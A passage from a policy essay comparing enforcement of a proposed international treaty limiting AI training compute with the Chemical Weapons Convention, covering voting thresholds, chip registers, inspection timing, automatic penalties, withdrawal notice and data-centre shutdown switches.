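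Ignoring abstentions could, however, let a few members penalise a state. If 30 of the 40 members abstained, seven votes to three would be enough, and few governments would respect the result. The treaty could prevent this by requiring votes in favour from, say, a third of all members as well as two thirds of the votes cast. A third would be 14 members in the invented treaty and 65 at the OPCW, where all three decisions would have met that minimum.

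No voting rule can make up for the absence of the states that matter most. If the 22 supporters included the countries that make AI chips and the machines for producing them, they could enforce an export limit even if the other 18 ignored it. But the penalty could have very little effect if the eight opponents included the United States and China. A small country's refusal to sell chemical weapons precursors has some effect because many countries have a chemical industry, whereas computing power is far more concentrated.

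### Where the comparison with chemical weapons breaks down

Investigators in Syria usually knew that someone had released a poison and had to find out who. A large data centre's buildings and power supply are hard to hide, and outsiders often know where it is and who owns it, but they can't see what its chips are doing. The same chips can run an existing chatbot or train a forbidden model, much as chlorine can be used to treat water or as a weapon.

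Inspectors with regular access could therefore determine who was responsible much faster than the IIT could. Scher and colleagues would require every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips to be in a declared facility, and states would update a register of serial numbers at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many.

Some violators would still be hard to identify. A company in one country could employ someone in a second who operates chips in a third. Smugglers could build up an undeclared stock of chips. Research on better training methods needs much less equipment and might leave no trace that a satellite could find. In these cases, the treaty body would need witnesses and intelligence, as the IIT did.

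The time available to respond is a bigger difference. The OPCW suspended Syria's voting rights four years after the first sarin attack at Ltamenah. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take around a week to complete a run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. At that rate, 16,000 H100s could reach the legal limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 17 hours, which is less than the 36 hours allowed for acknowledging a complaint.

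One such run would not necessarily be a disaster, because the drafters set the limit below the level they consider dangerous. A run a thousand times larger would occupy 100,000 H100s for about 16 weeks. Inspectors would have time to notice it and governments to react, if governments did not first have to negotiate a new mandate, as OPCW members had to in 2018.

A slow procedure would also give the violation time to become easier to repeat. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that each year, better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third of what it was. If that continued for four years, a model that once took 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take about 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup>, or 81 times less. That is barely above the level at which their monitoring starts. Their ban on research is meant to prevent such improvements, but it is the part of the agreement that inspectors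 would find hardest to check.

States may also be less willing to give up advanced AI than chemical weapons. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Most armies could do without nerve gas because they had explosives, and some had nuclear weapons, but a government that expects AI to decide future wars has no substitute for it.

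Some researchers think this pessimism is based on a mistaken view of what states want. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer that neither race but will race if it expects the other to. If leaders understood how dangerous the race was, strong enforcement might be unnecessary. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the US and China.

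If they are right, an AI treaty needs good inspections more than heavy penalties, because each side mainly wants proof that the other has stopped. Assad, by contrast, gained from using chlorine whatever other states did. But the argument depends on both governments believing that winning the race would be nearly as bad as losing it. Finke puts the American lead at around seven months. Penalties would matter if a leader thought that lead was long enough to build superintelligence first and do it safely, because that leader would still be tempted to cheat.

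### Automatic penalties

A treaty body could avoid slow votes by making some penalties automatic. The OPCW has only one such penalty, the loss of a vote for long-unpaid dues, and it works because unpaid dues are easy to check. An AI treaty could use equally simple triggers, such as a missing chip register or a refusal to admit inspectors within 24 hours. An automatic penalty for research that "materially advances toward" superintelligence would be reckless, because deciding which research does so takes judgement.

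Even simple triggers for penalties can catch the wrong states. In the OPCW's early years, automatic suspension would have applied to much of the membership, mostly governments that were slow with paperwork.

An automatic rule would also have penalised the leading powers. Koplow (2012), in *Train Wreck*, wrote that both the United States and Russia were violating the Convention, after both missed their destruction deadlines. *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2017) describes the way members handled the delays as an informal noncompliance procedure. Under an automatic rule, the United States would have had no vote until it finished destroying its stockpile in July 2023. It might have left the Convention or stopped paying its contributions long before then, and the stockpile would have been no safer.

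False alarms are another danger. If inspectors checked 1,000 declared data centres four times a year with a method that wrongly signalled a violation in 1% of checks, they would get about 40 false alarms a year. If the method also caught two real violations that year, only one alarm in 21 would be genuine. It would make no sense to seize chips after every alarm, but pausing new training permits at the site until inspectors had visited would be reasonable, because the pause would be short and easy to reverse.

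For heavier penalties, a treaty could make the penalty apply unless members vote to stop it. The Convention already treats challenge inspections this way, since they go ahead unless members vote to stop them. The Security Council did the same for sanctions in 2015, when it agreed to lift its measures against Iran under the nuclear deal. If a party to the deal complained, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so the veto helped the accuser. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, and the sanctions formally returned that September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them.

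With a two-member council, a reversed vote would allow the United States to penalise China by itself, and China to do the same in return. Either might be tempted to use this power in a trade dispute. A larger council could require several members to support a complaint before the time limit began to run, which would slow the procedure by a few days but make abuse harder.

### Refusing to join, and leaving

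Tougher penalties give a leading power less reason to sign a treaty. On 29 September 2026, for example, AI executives and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment that leaves audits to the companies' own boards. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, notes that the commitment provides for no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can define the scope of their own oversight. The same administration had taken two models offline in June, so it is willing to coerce AI companies, but it has shown much less sign of wanting anyone else to have that power.

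Both MIRI-linked drafts try to penalise countries that stay out by letting only members own large groups of AI chips or the factories that make them. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, similarly restricted trade in the banned chemicals with countries that had not joined. The drafts' restriction could bring in most countries that import chips, but it would put little pressure on the United States, whose participation would be needed to impose it on everyone else.

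Members could also leave. Both drafts require 12 months' notice, compared with the Convention's 90 days, and in that time the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. A government that leaves probably wants to use them, so it may not comply. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and later tested a bomb. The drafters acknowledge that the sanctions that followed did not stop it.

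Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal instead. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips to catch up and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. He also warns that violations are more likely if an agreement leaves too little room for national decisions. A short notice period could keep a nervous government inside the treaty longer, but it would give the others little time to respond if that government left in order to race.

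The website draft mentions stronger barriers to leaving but does not adopt them. The United States and China could each install switches in the other's data centres to shut them down permanently. Chips could need regular approval from several countries, or members could move important data centres to third countries that could seize them. Under these measures, even a leading power could lose the use of chips or data centres from the day it left.

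The switches would also give a rival control over computers that a country might need in a war. During a crisis over Taiwan, for example, an American president could not be sure that China would use its switch only to enforce the treaty, and Chinese leaders would have the same worry about the United States. Each side would have a reason to hide some chips, which is the violation the switches are supposed to deter. Licences that expire slowly and need several countries to block them would be safer, because countries in a dispute would have time to talk before any chips stopped working.
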